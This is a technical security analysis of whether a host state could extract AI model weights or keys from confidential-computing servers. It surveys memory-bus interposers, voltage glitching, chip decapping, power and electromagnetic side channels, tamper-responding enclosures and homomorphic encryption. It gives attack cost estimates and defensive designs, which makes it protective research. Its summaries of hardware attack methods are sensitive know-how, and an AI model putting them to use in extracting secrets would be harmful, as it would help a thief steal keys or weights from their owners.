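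Intel and AMD both answered that physical attacks are outside the scope of their products. Intel said this about WireTap and Battering RAM, and later wrote that TEE.fail "does not change" that statement. AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

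The companies' decision to leave physical access out of scope is defensible. They had published these limits before the attacks, and a processor can't do much about a device on wires outside it without new hardware. Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically and said a memory-encryption feature in some Xeons can provide additional protection against Battering RAM. But the encryption in TDX didn't stop TEE.fail or DDRop.

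Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing promises to protect data even from the cloud provider, who owns the building. They say one way to install their device is through access compelled by law enforcement or governments. When KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, it mentioned data-center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed, and said the attack would leave no trace.

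The researchers are right that the threat is realistic, at least from a host state. A state can order a hosting company to accept a memory interposer, as it could with the capture device in the EncroChat case. But Intel and AMD are right about what they promised. A developer that relies on TDX or SEV-SNP against a host state is counting on protection that the manufacturers say in writing they don't provide.

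AMD has defended against some physical attacks even though it considers them outside its threat model. It added the startup check against BadRAM, and in December 2025 it released firmware against another physical attack, which AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls outside the threat model. AMD seems willing to fix a physical attack if new firmware is enough.

Updates aren't enough to stop the interposers. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors. Software can make dictionaries of known ciphertexts less useful by filling half of every block with a counter that starts at a random value and changes with each write, so that the same data no longer gives the same ciphertext. This doubles the memory the protected data needs, which is acceptable for a few keys. But developers can do this only in their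 own programs, and it doesn't stop DDRop from discarding writes.

Restoring freshness would require new processors and some loss of speed, and as of 2026 Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for such a fix. A server that a developer installs in the host state this year will probably remain vulnerable until the developer replaces it.

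## Can a state read secrets out of the chips themselves?

If better memory encryption, or sending keys straight to the GPU, made memory interposers useless, the state would have to extract secrets from the chips themselves, which usually takes a laboratory.

### Enclosed, not encrypted

While a model answers requests, its weights are in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that share a sealed package with the GPU's processor. The wires between the memory and the processor are so short and numerous that a B200 GPU can read all 192 gigabytes of its memory about 40 times a second.

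Other sources also disagree about whether the GPU encrypts this memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey written before NVIDIA had finished the software, expected the H100 to have a memory encryption engine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 lacks one and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, introduces it. According to *CloakLM*, both generations keep the weights in HBM as plaintext behind access controls, because encryption would slow every read.

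NVIDIA's own documents fit *CloakLM* best. NVIDIA left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers. The evidence for Blackwell is indirect. NVIDIA (2025) writes in its release notes for confidential mode that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to them. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, has no such line, so the B200's HBM is very probably unencrypted too. Some of the confusion may come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories" without explaining which memories.

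The weights are in the package in readable form, but NVIDIA has blocked the easy ways to read them. In confidential mode, the GPU's debug port is off, and the server's management controller can see little more than whether the card is healthy. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) adds that switching the mode on or off resets the GPU, which then keeps its memory locked until the contents are wiped. This is meant to stop the attack that Halderman's group used on ordinary computers. But NVIDIA promises protection only against "basic physical attacks". It lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, and these include nearly everything a state laboratory would try.

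### Glitching a security processor

Voltage glitching, the method that broke the Xbox One, also works on server processors. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used it on the security processor in three generations of AMD's EPYC chips, up to Milan. A brief drop in voltage at the right moment made the startup code accept a signing key that wasn't AMD's, so the security processor ran their firmware. The researchers then extracted the secrets used to derive the chip's attestation keys and could calculate valid keys for any firmware version.

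The attack used cheap off-the-shelf parts and did not destroy the chip. Finding the right moment to attack takes an expert, but repeating the attack on another chip of the same type is much easier. Afterwards, the attacker can forge attestations without going near the server again.

A developer should refuse Milan chips anyway, because the firmware flaws described earlier expose the same secret. It is less clear whether AMD's newer processors resist glitching. Asad and colleagues write that AMD still tracks fault-injection attacks in its advisories. They list glitching as an attack that can break a TEE and that AMD's design doesn't cover.

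The closest public result for NVIDIA is an attack on the Tegra X2, a smaller processor used in cars. Otto Bittner and colleagues, also in 2021, glitched it into starting a hidden factory test program and extracted keys that decrypt later startup stages. There seems to be no published glitching attack on the security processors of an H100 or B200. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's own boot ROM checks the first firmware, as does a separate microcontroller on boards that have one. Whoever holds the server can tamper with that microcontroller, so the main obstacle is the boot ROM inside the GPU.

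### Opening the package

A laboratory can also open the package and read the chip directly. Gu and colleagues exclude this from their study of NVIDIA's confidential mode. They describe modern GPU packages as dense layers of wiring and protective material, and they expect an attempt to probe the HBM to have a high chance of ruining the silicon. A B200 also uses up to a kilowatt, and its cooling plate sits on the surface that the laboratory would want to reach. (It would use much less while idle.)

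Fuses are an easier target than HBM because they keep their contents without power. In January 2025, the security company IOActive was among the winners of Raspberry Pi's contest to extract a secret from the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. IOActive opened the chip and used an ion beam to read the secret from its one-time-programmable memory, which serves the same purpose as fuses. The RP2350 is far simpler than a GPU, but it was new and Raspberry Pi had designed it to resist attack.

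Some probing uses light instead of needles. In 2017, Shahin Tajik and colleagues shone an infrared laser through the back of a programmable chip and used the reflections to follow the data inside. They got past the encryption protecting the chip's configuration in less than ten working days, and the chip kept running. Chipmakers use the same kind of equipment to find faults in their own products, and laboratories rent it out. But that chip was made with 28-nanometer technology, and Blackwell's transistors are packed much more tightly, so one laser spot covers many of them and their signals mix.

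Researchers have read keys out of simpler chips, both by methods that destroy the chip and by methods that work while it is running. None of these results comes from a data-center accelerator.

### Power and radio signals

A chip uses slightly more or less power depending on the bits it processes, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic fields. An attacker can use these variations to recover a key one byte at a time. They guess a byte, predict how the power should vary over thousands of operations if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with measurements. A wrong guess matches only by chance. A 32-byte key therefore takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256. The method needs good sensors, statistics and patience, and it leaves the chip intact.

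Loading a model may give the state unusually good conditions for this. The loader decrypts 62.5 billion blocks, and the state already has the encrypted form of each. If the developer uses one key for every block, a single load gives the state billions of measurements of that key. The processor works on many blocks at high speed, which blurs the signal but doesn't fully protect the key. In 2020 the Platypus attack recovered AES keys from SGX enclaves using only the processor's built-in power readings, after a day or more of measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) lists a 2025 power attack on both SGX and TDX. A developer can make such attacks much harder by encrypting each small part of the weights under its own key.

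Most researchers who have attacked AI workloads have recovered a model's architecture, not its weights. *DeepTheft* (2023) recovered architectures from power measurements, and it cites earlier work that placed a magnetic sensor costing about $3 next to a GPU's power cable. Knowing the architecture wouldn't help a state that still lacks the weights.

Péter Horváth and colleagues went further with an attack called BarraCUDA. They recovered actual weights of image-recognition networks from the electromagnetic signals of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and cameras. So a GPU's calculations can leak weights. But these networks have millions of weights, not a trillion, and a B200 runs thousands of calculations at once for many customers. Even at an optimistic one second per weight, recovering a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years.

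### Watching which memory a program uses

Two recent attacks on confidential virtual machines sound as if they might give the state the weights without any laboratory.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines signals such as page faults and response times into a record of which 64-byte pieces of memory a program touches. Although the hypervisor can't read a TDX virtual machine's memory, it can block every page except one, so that the virtual machine triggers a fault whenever it moves to another page. For finer detail, the hypervisor measures how long the processor takes to respond to a request for a particular address, since the response time depends on whether the virtual machine has just used that address.

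They used the record to read customers' prompts. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program on the CPU looks up each piece of text in a table, and the addresses of the lookups reveal the text. Prompts reconstructed from a single record were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3.

TDXRay did not recover weights. A model uses its weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values, so the addresses reveal almost nothing about them. TDXRay did recover an AES key, but from older AES software that looks up values in tables. A loader can avoid this by using the processor's built-in AES instructions. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) notice, software inside the TEE can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) notice recommends similar precautions but calls the technique out of scope. Hornetz and colleagues add that a virtual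 machine can detect the spying, because it causes extra page faults and cache misses.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does target weights. It attacked neural networks on AMD processors whose hypervisor could still read the ciphertext in memory. A neural network writes billions of intermediate results to memory, and because the encryption is deterministic, the pattern of repeated ciphertexts depends partly on the weights. The researchers trained a second network to turn these patterns into weights for a substitute model. The attack needed no knowledge of the victim network's structure and, for a yes-or-no task, only one run of that network.

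The substitutes were new weights, not copies of the originals, and did the victims' tasks, such as classifying images or chest X-rays, with 77 to 97 percent accuracy. For a task with many possible answers, the method builds a separate substitute for each answer and may require observing as many runs as there are answers. A language model selects every token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, so it isn't obvious how to apply the method to one. AMD's ciphertext hiding and Intel's practice of returning a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext also block the attack. A device on the memory wires would bring the leak back, but only for work done on the CPU.

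*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* describes an attack that comes closer to recovering exact weights. The attack recovered a network's first layer from an SGX enclave with an average error under 1 percent, using 20 queries per input for each weight, but it also falls far short of recovering a whole language model.

None of this proves that language models are safe from such attacks. The 2026 survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* notes that nobody has systematically studied how these models' particular patterns of memory use leak from TEEs.

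### A terabyte or 48 bytes

The state can try to read the weights directly, or it can copy a chip's identity key and use it to request the weights' decryption key from the developer. *Telescope*, a 2026 software attack by Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, leaks memory from a TDX virtual machine at 52.6 bits per second, which is fast enough to steal a key but too slow to steal a terabyte of weights.

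| | Reading the weights | Copying an identity key |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 1 terabyte | 48 bytes (on an H100) |
| Chips to read | at least 6, normally 8 | 1 |
| Power during the attack | always on | may be off if the laboratory reads the fuses |
| Result | the weights | the ability to impersonate the chip |

A terabyte of weights needs at least six GPUs with 192 gigabytes each. On a standard server, the developer would spread the weights over all eight GPUs, with 125 gigabytes on each, and the state would have to read all eight while the power stays on. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page says confidential mode extends to the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs in a rack, so a developer could spread the weights even more thinly.

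If one attempt in ten succeeds, the state needs ten chips on average to copy a key and about 80 to read the weights, ten for each eighth of the model. The figure of 80 assumes that the developer divides the model the same way on every server, so that pieces from different servers fit together. If opening one GPU crashes its server, the state needs about 80 loaded servers. After an open seizure it can't reload any of them, because the developer has stopped sending keys.

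Even a laboratory that opens the chips successfully only gains access to the wires. Each HBM stack sends data over 1,024 lines, so the 64 stacks in eight B200s have 65,536 lines. Moving a single probe to a new line every hour, the laboratory would need seven and a half years to cover them all. More probes would speed this up, but placing them without damage is the hard part.

(A fault that switched off the GPU's firewall, or skipped the wipe after a reset, would make all this unnecessary. The weights would still be in memory in plaintext, and the state could copy them out over the normal connection in seconds. Nobody has publicly shown such a fault, but it worries me more than needles would — or rather, it should worry a developer more.)

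Copying a key avoids the need to read large amounts of data from the chip. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each H100's fuses and destroys all other copies, so the chip is the only place to get it. An H100 costs roughly $30,000. Ruining a hundred of them for practice would cost a state about $3 million, around 4 percent of RAND's figure for training GPT-4.

In today's designs, the CPU is still the main target because the key server sends the data key to the CPU's virtual machine. If developers start sending keys straight to the GPU, the GPU's identity key becomes the main target.

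Revoking the copied key helps only if it happens before the state's first successful request. A better defense is to deregister any chip that goes offline for more than a few hours without explanation. A chip in a laboratory can't renew its lease, so the state wouldn't have time to dissolve the package and read the fuses. Stealing the key before the chip enters service doesn't help if the theft destroys the chip, because a destroyed chip can't be installed and registered. Glitching and power measurement are more dangerous because the chip still works afterwards and the state can pass off the outage as a repair. Whether an attack destroys the chip may therefore matter more than how much the attack costs.

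### What states may know that researchers don't

Intelligence agencies have more money than university groups, can work on one chip for years, and have strong reasons not to publish. RAND's experts made a similar point about hacking operations. These advantages make it likely that some states are ahead of published research, but they don't show by how much.

Documents from Edward Snowden, published by The Intercept in 2015, show that the US government was funding attempts to extract secrets from a mass-market processor more than a decade ago. At a yearly conference sponsored by the CIA, researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, presented work on extracting a secret key from Apple's A4, then a recent phone chip. One project measured the chip's power use and another physically took it apart. The documents don't show whether either succeeded.

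The FBI's trouble getting into iPhones is only weak evidence that the most capable states would struggle to read secrets out of chips, because an intelligence agency with a better method might not risk exposing it in a criminal case.

The gap between what university groups and states can do is probably smallest for cheap attacks such as glitching, where university groups can try nearly everything a state can. It is probably largest for opening the newest packages, which requires expensive machines and a supply of chips that can be destroyed. States with an advanced chip industry already have people who probe such chips professionally. Most states that might host a foreign data center don't, and would need an ally or a contractor.

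A developer facing one of the most capable states should assume that the state can copy a chip's identity key, given months and enough spare chips. If the state lacks a laboratory that can do this, the memory interposer is the more immediate danger.

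## What would a server that resists its holder need, and what would it cost?

The first version of Intel's SGX, on ordinary PCs, would have stopped most memory interposers, because it guaranteed freshness (that data read from memory is the latest version). A server that keeps its secrets from whoever holds it would need that guarantee back, or accelerators that don't depend on the CPU's protection. It would also need a casing that erases the secrets when someone breaks in. Engineers have built all of these on a small scale, but an AI server is much larger and hotter than anything they have protected this way.

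### A tree of counters

A processor can detect altered data by storing a checksum next to each 64-byte line of memory. It calculates the checksum from the data and its address with a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't make a valid checksum for new data. But *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the attacker can put back an old line together with its old checksum, and the two still match.

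To prevent this, the processor gives each line a counter that goes up with every write, and includes the counter in the line's checksum. The attacker must not be able to restore the old counter too, and there are too many counters to keep inside the chip. So the processor stores them in ordinary memory in small groups, and protects each group with a checksum that depends on a counter one level up. It stores and protects those counters the same way, and so on up to a single group (the root) that never leaves the chip. To restore an old line, the attacker would have to restore an old counter at every level, including the root, which they can't reach. *The Secure Machine* (2018) describes the classic form of this structure, a hash tree or Merkle tree, which uses hashes instead of counters.

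Early SGX also mixed the counter into the encryption, which would have made TEE.fail's dictionary useless. Its tree would have exposed DDRop's missing writes.

How deep would the tree be for a server? According to *Phoenix* (2019), each group in an SGX-style tree holds eight counters. One terabyte of memory is 2^40 bytes, or 2^34 lines of 64 bytes. Each level divides the number by eight, which is 2^3, so the tree needs 34/3 levels, or 12 after rounding up. The 96 megabytes that Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues give for early SGX need seven. That doesn't look like a big difference, but the levels themselves are much larger:

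| Level, from the bottom | Size for 96 megabytes | Size for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 MB | 128 GB |
| 2 | 1.5 MB | 16 GB |
| 3 | 192 KB | 2 GB |
| 4 | 24 KB | 256 MB |
| 5 | 3 KB | 32 MB |
| 6 | under 1 KB | 4 MB |
| 7 and above | under 1 KB | under 1 MB |

Suppose the processor can spare 5 megabytes of its own fast memory for the tree. On the PC, everything above the bottom level fits, so checking a line takes at most one extra read from main memory. On the server, the five lowest levels don't fit, so a check can take up to five extra reads. The server's tree also takes up about 146 gigabytes. *SecScale* (2024) gives the longer checks as the reason Intel limited SGX's protected memory on these PCs to 128 or 256 megabytes, part of which went to the tree.

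Estimates of the slowdown vary a lot. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) cites a 2007 design that cut the slowdown from 12.1 to 1.8 percent, though the protection data still took up 21.5 percent extra memory. Programs probably used much less memory in 2007. In Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues' simulations, a system with a modern tree (64 branches per node) was about 16 percent slower on average than their own design, and the worst-affected program ran at about a third of the speed.

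Their design, SecDDR, has no tree. The processor and the memory module both count the transfers between them and use the count to disguise each checksum on the wires, so an old checksum no longer fits when an attacker replays it. This reduces speed by about 1 percent, but it requires a new processor and a small circuit in the memory chips. The 1 percent version keeps the deterministic encryption, so an attacker could still use a dictionary of ciphertexts. A version with varying encryption is slower because the processor has to fetch counters again. The researchers designed the memory to detect when an attacker keeps a write from arriving. But DDRop also blocks the memory's error messages, so a manufacturer would have to test the design against that attack before relying on it.

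### Weights that never change

A tree over the whole terabyte may be unnecessary, because most of it would protect weights, which don't change while the model runs. *MGX* (2020), a memory-protection design for accelerators, describes a checksum made from the data, its address and a version number. Normally each line of memory has its own version number, and a tree protects those numbers. But the loader writes each line of weights only once, so a single version number covers all of them and fits inside the chip.

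Replacing the weights with old data wouldn't reveal them. DDRop worked on page tables and on the record of a virtual machine's measurement, which are much smaller than the weights and, unlike them, change. With 2-megabyte pages and 8 bytes per page, the lowest level of the page tables for a terabyte takes up 4 megabytes, which early SGX could have protected on a PC. The loader's variables need freshness too, since an attacker who restores an old one may be able to change what the program does next. Still, a tree over a few gigabytes would probably be enough, with plain checksums for the weights.

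Freshness therefore adds less overhead than the figure of 12 levels suggests, but it is still unavailable, because only chipmakers can add it, and only to new processors.

### Accelerators that lock out the host

The CPU's memory would matter much less if the CPU never had the key or the decrypted weights. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Huawei's Zurich research center. It runs on the Ascend 910A, a Huawei accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, and treats the rest of the server as hostile. They changed the accelerator's firmware and software but not its hardware.

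The accelerator has its own root key and uses it to agree on a secret directly with the developer. The host computer copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory and gives the order to run it. Before decrypting anything, the accelerator removes the host's access to that part of memory. If the host interrupts this step, the decryption never starts. The accelerator encrypts each answer before letting the host read it.

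Protecting the memory isn't enough, because the host also chooses which programs the accelerator runs. A hostile host could add a command that copies part of the weights into the answer. The accelerator encrypts answers with the customer's key, but if the customer is the host state, it can decrypt them. So the accelerator decrypts the weights only after verifying that the programs are the developer's own and in the right order.

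All this slowed Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights by less than 0.1 percent, and it would make an interposer on the CPU's memory useless for stealing the weights. But a one-terabyte model would need at least 32 of these accelerators, and the researchers tested only one, so they didn't have to protect links between accelerators. NVIDIA's later Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

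Dhar and colleagues assume that nobody can extract the accelerator's root key, and they exclude side channels. The weights are also unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. A state with a good chip laboratory could therefore still try to get the weights through any of these weaknesses.

### A casing that erases its secrets

To stop the laboratory, the server has to detect the break-in and erase its secrets before the intruder reaches them. The usual way is to wrap the device in a mesh of thin conducting tracks. A circuit keeps measuring the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds). If a drill cuts or moves a track, the reading changes and the circuit erases the keys. The circuit has a battery, so it keeps working when the device is unplugged. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how AI chips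 could enforce rules on their own use, lists further sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes.

The US government certifies such devices under a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. According to Trenton Systems, a computer maker, Level 1 doesn't require extensive physical protection. At Level 3, a device with removable covers has to erase its secrets when someone opens them. Level 4 requires an envelope around the whole device that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure of the secrets. A Level 4 device must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults.

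*Technical Options* counted four Level 4 devices on sale in 2025, from IBM and a small company, Private Machines. IBM's devices are successors to the 4758. The ENFORCER R1 from Private Machines, covered by NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), is closer to what a developer would need because it is a small general-purpose server. According to HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, outsiders can't get at the server's data "even with physical access and even when compelled", which no chipmaker promises about confidential computing.

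This is a vendor's claim, but there is no publicly known break of either company's current devices. (Sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* page shows that the R1's certificate expired on 23 May 2026, and its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a successor was waiting for review in September 2025.) A bigger problem for the developer is that none of the hardware versions on the certificate is an AI accelerator. They appear to be named after compact server boards with ordinary, low-power CPUs.

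Erasing the secrets is also harder on an AI server. A 32-byte key can be erased almost instantly, but the GPUs also hold a terabyte of decrypted weights. A B200 could overwrite its whole memory in about 25 milliseconds if it still works and responds to commands. If the circuit cuts the power instead, the weights take seconds to fade, or minutes if the memory is cold.

Encrypting the GPU's memory with a key inside the GPU would be better, because erasing that key would make the weights unreadable at once. *Technical Options* estimates very roughly that encrypting all memory traffic on an H100 would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 3 percent for the NVLink traffic. Dedicated circuits would probably reduce that load. NVIDIA's argument for leaving GPU memory unencrypted is weaker for a server that has to erase itself.

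Some enclosures work without a battery by calculating the key from electrical properties of the mesh, which differ slightly between units and which nobody can copy. The key doesn't exist anywhere while the power is off, and cutting the mesh permanently changes those properties. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that calculates the key at startup and then uses the same mesh as an alarm. The design would suit servers that spend weeks in transit or in customs. Once the server is running, though, the key is in its circuits like any other key, and calculating it can take seconds, so the enclosure still needs the alarm.

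### Heat and repairs

A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the GPUs in a rack of 72 would give off up to 86 kilowatts. That heat has to get out through an envelope with no gap big enough for a probe.

*Technical Options* suggests several ways to cool a tamper-resistant enclosure. A thin mesh could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat very well. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path inside. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe has to go through the wall. The closed loop looks the most practical for a whole rack, since such racks already use liquid cooling.

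Repairs may be a bigger problem. Ideally, nobody would open the enclosure after the manufacturer closes it. Suppose each GPU has a 5 percent chance of failing each year. A sealed rack of 72 has only a 2.5 percent chance of getting through its first year without a failure, and after three years about ten of its GPUs will have failed. The developer would have to buy about a sixth more GPUs than it needs and keep the extras in the rack as spares. That is affordable, at least in racks like the NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches and can take over from any other. Spares are harder to use in Google's systems, which connect each chip to its neighbors in a grid.

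A failed switch, pump or power supply could still shut down the whole rack unless the designers keep these parts outside the enclosure or install duplicates.

Putting a separate enclosure around each accelerator would avoid some of this, because the operator could replace a dead accelerator without opening the others. On a standard server, an attacker who got into one enclosure would also get only an eighth of the model, instead of all of it as with a sealed rack. But the mesh would have to fit around a particular chip and its cooling, so it would need a redesign for each generation. *Technical Options* therefore predicts that larger enclosures would be quicker to develop.

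No company or laboratory seems to have publicly demonstrated a tamper-responding enclosure for AI accelerators, and there is no published price for one. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption, but doesn't describe it as having an enclosure. It also cites a prototype that detects tampering from changes in the radio signals inside an enclosure, but this has so far been tested only with metal probes. Secrecy may be one reason for the lack of progress. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government has withheld some of its own anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive, and recommends releasing or licensing it.

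### What the SL5 standard requires

The draft SL5 standard combines these protections with strict control of the building. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft requires tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the accelerator's computing cores, not just the part that stores its keys. The accelerator must control access to its own memory and run only signed code, including the small programs that do individual calculations. It must also prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines several approved operations to extract data. They name Ascend-CC as a promising approach to this.

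According to the draft, "gaps remain relative to SL5 requirements" in the accelerators now on sale. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU to isolate their memory and check their code, and "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks". Chipmakers have to plan the missing features years before they make a chip, so AI companies would have to ask for them now. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group that wrote the draft, is less hopeful. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says that on the current path, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

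The draft also doesn't cover the service that a developer would run in a host state. It is meant for models that a company trains and uses internally, on a network with no outside connections, so a server that answers customers over the internet violates that requirement. The individual measures can still be useful there, but most of them assume that the developer controls the site.

| What the draft requires | What a host state could do |
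|---|---|
| Two cleared employees in the server area at all times | Order both of them out |
| Alarms that bring guards within 5 to 15 minutes | Stop the guards at the gate |
| Shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels | Open the rack and put the antenna inside |
| A hardware cap on outbound data | Connect a cable on the inner side of the cap |
| Signed code only, checked by the accelerator | Look for a flaw in the signed code, or use a glitch to skip the check |
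| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Try to get in without setting it off |

Only the measures in the last two rows still work when the state controls the building.

Shielding, for example, is expensive but adds little protection here. The draft calls for a 100-decibel reduction in signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which would leave one ten-billionth of their power. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that current data-center standards rarely require enough protection of this kind outside classified sites. Shielded racks do exist, at least for ordinary computers. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* page lists up to 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz, and a newer ventilated rack from ETS-Lindgren (2026) reaches up to 80. Both are air-cooled, so a rack that gives off 86 kilowatts of heat would need a different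 design. Shielding would also only stop someone listening from outside the rack, such as from across the street. The host state's engineers could open the rack and listen from inside, unless opening it also triggered an alarm that erased the keys.

### A narrow way out

The cap on outbound data works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A device that physically limits the flow of data out of the site can let the answers through while making it impractically slow to send out the weights.

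Suppose a server with eight GPUs produces 10,000 tokens per second, or about 40 kilobytes of text. If the cap allows just that much, a thief who uses all of it, leaving nothing for customers, needs about 290 days to get a terabyte out. A site with a hundred servers needs a hundred times the capacity. Every server has the same weights, so a thief who controls them all can send a different piece from each and get the terabyte out in less than three days. The cap therefore protects a large commercial service much less than a small research site. It also doesn't protect the key, which is no larger than eight tokens of text.

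Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. They suggest reducing the outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the site.

A host state wouldn't wait 290 days, because it could use the cables behind a cap placed at the edge of the building. A cap there would still stop a hacker abroad or a dishonest employee. The developer would do better to put the cap inside the tamper-responding enclosure, on the only data connection that leaves it. The state would then have to break into the enclosure to get around the cap, and by then the weights should be gone. Adding the cap would cost little once the enclosure exists, and it would give real protection against flaws in the serving software, though not against theft of the key.

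Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding", with the government owning them and the US Department of Defense involved in physical security. A developer can't buy that protection in another country, because the host state won't let a foreign army guard a data center against its own police.

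### False alarms and practice units

Tamper response works without guards, but an earthquake, a failed cooling pump or a worn-out battery can set it off by mistake.

If each server has one false alarm per year, a site with a hundred servers has about two a week. Each time, the developer has to decide whether to send the keys again. If it always sends them, the state can hide a real attempt among the false alarms. A stricter developer could have each alarm destroy the accelerators. *Technical Options* describes ways to do this, such as discharging a large capacitor into the chip. At about $30,000 per accelerator, an alarm on a server with eight of them would cost $240,000, and the site's hundred false alarms would cost $24 million a year. The state could also set off alarms on purpose to make the developer give up or reduce the alarms' sensitivity.

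Sending an inspector after each alarm would be a reasonable compromise. Fortanix, which makes an appliance for storing keys, tells its customers to inspect the seals regularly and to stop using the appliance if one is broken or missing. If the host state keeps the inspector out, the developer should assume the server has been tampered with.

As with chips, the state can practice first. If anyone can buy the enclosure, the state's laboratory can take fifty apart, learn where the mesh runs and how quickly the circuit reacts, and attack the developer's server only when it is confident of success. Partly for this reason, manufacturers publish little about how their enclosures work. *Technical Options* concludes that states can likely defeat the best current enclosures, although it can't estimate the cost per device.

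A developer could order enclosures that are sold to no one else and count every one of them. The state would then have to practice on the developer's own servers, and each failure would erase the keys and raise an alarm abroad. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the developer leaves the country after three unexplained alarms, the state has a 27 percent chance of getting in first. If it could practice on fifty units beforehand, its chance would be much higher. Controlling the supply of enclosures may therefore protect a server in a host state more than a better mesh would.

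## Could the weights stay encrypted while the model runs?

An enclosure has to erase its secrets because the server inside it holds decrypted weights. If the server could run the model without decrypting anything, the host state could open every chip and find only data it couldn't read. Cryptographers know several ways to compute with data that the computer can't read. One of them would make possession of the server nearly useless to the state, but so far it is much too slow for a large language model.

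### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001, and the developer encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. A weight of 3 might become 3 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,060, and an input of 2 might become 2 + 23 × 1,001 = 23,025. A server without the key multiplies the encrypted numbers and gets 1,313,806,500. The developer divides this by 1,001, and the remainder is 6, the product of 3 and 2. Addition works too, since 57,060 + 23,025 = 80,085, which leaves a remainder of 5.

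The toy scheme is easy to break. Anyone who knows that 57,060 stands for 3 can subtract the 3 to get a multiple of the key, and two such multiples are usually enough to find the key. Real schemes therefore add a small random error to every encrypted number, and scale the numbers up first so that the error stays in the last digits. At a scale of 100 (and with a much larger key), the 3 might become 304 and the 2 might become 197. Their product is 59,888, which represents about 5.99 because multiplying the numbers also multiplies their scales, to 10,000.

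The error hardly matters there, but the hidden number has grown from hundreds to tens of thousands. Once that number outgrows the key, the remainder is meaningless. The server has to keep scaling results down and, after a limited number of multiplications, refresh them with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *FHEON* (2025), a toolkit for encrypted neural networks, credits Craig Gentry with showing in 2009 that unlimited computation on encrypted data was possible.

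Researchers who work on encrypted language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate these numbers, so researchers have to approximate every other step in a model, such as a square root or an exponential, using additions and multiplications.

### Whose secret is it?

In most reports of language models running on encrypted data, the customer encrypts the prompt so that the server can't read it, but the server holds the weights unencrypted. These reports are easy to mistake for evidence that the weights can stay encrypted too. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as the setup for private inference with language models.

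Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, surveyed 62 systems and found 49 that protect both the prompt and the model. But they define model privacy as hiding the weights from the customer, while a developer running its model in a host state needs to hide them from the server.

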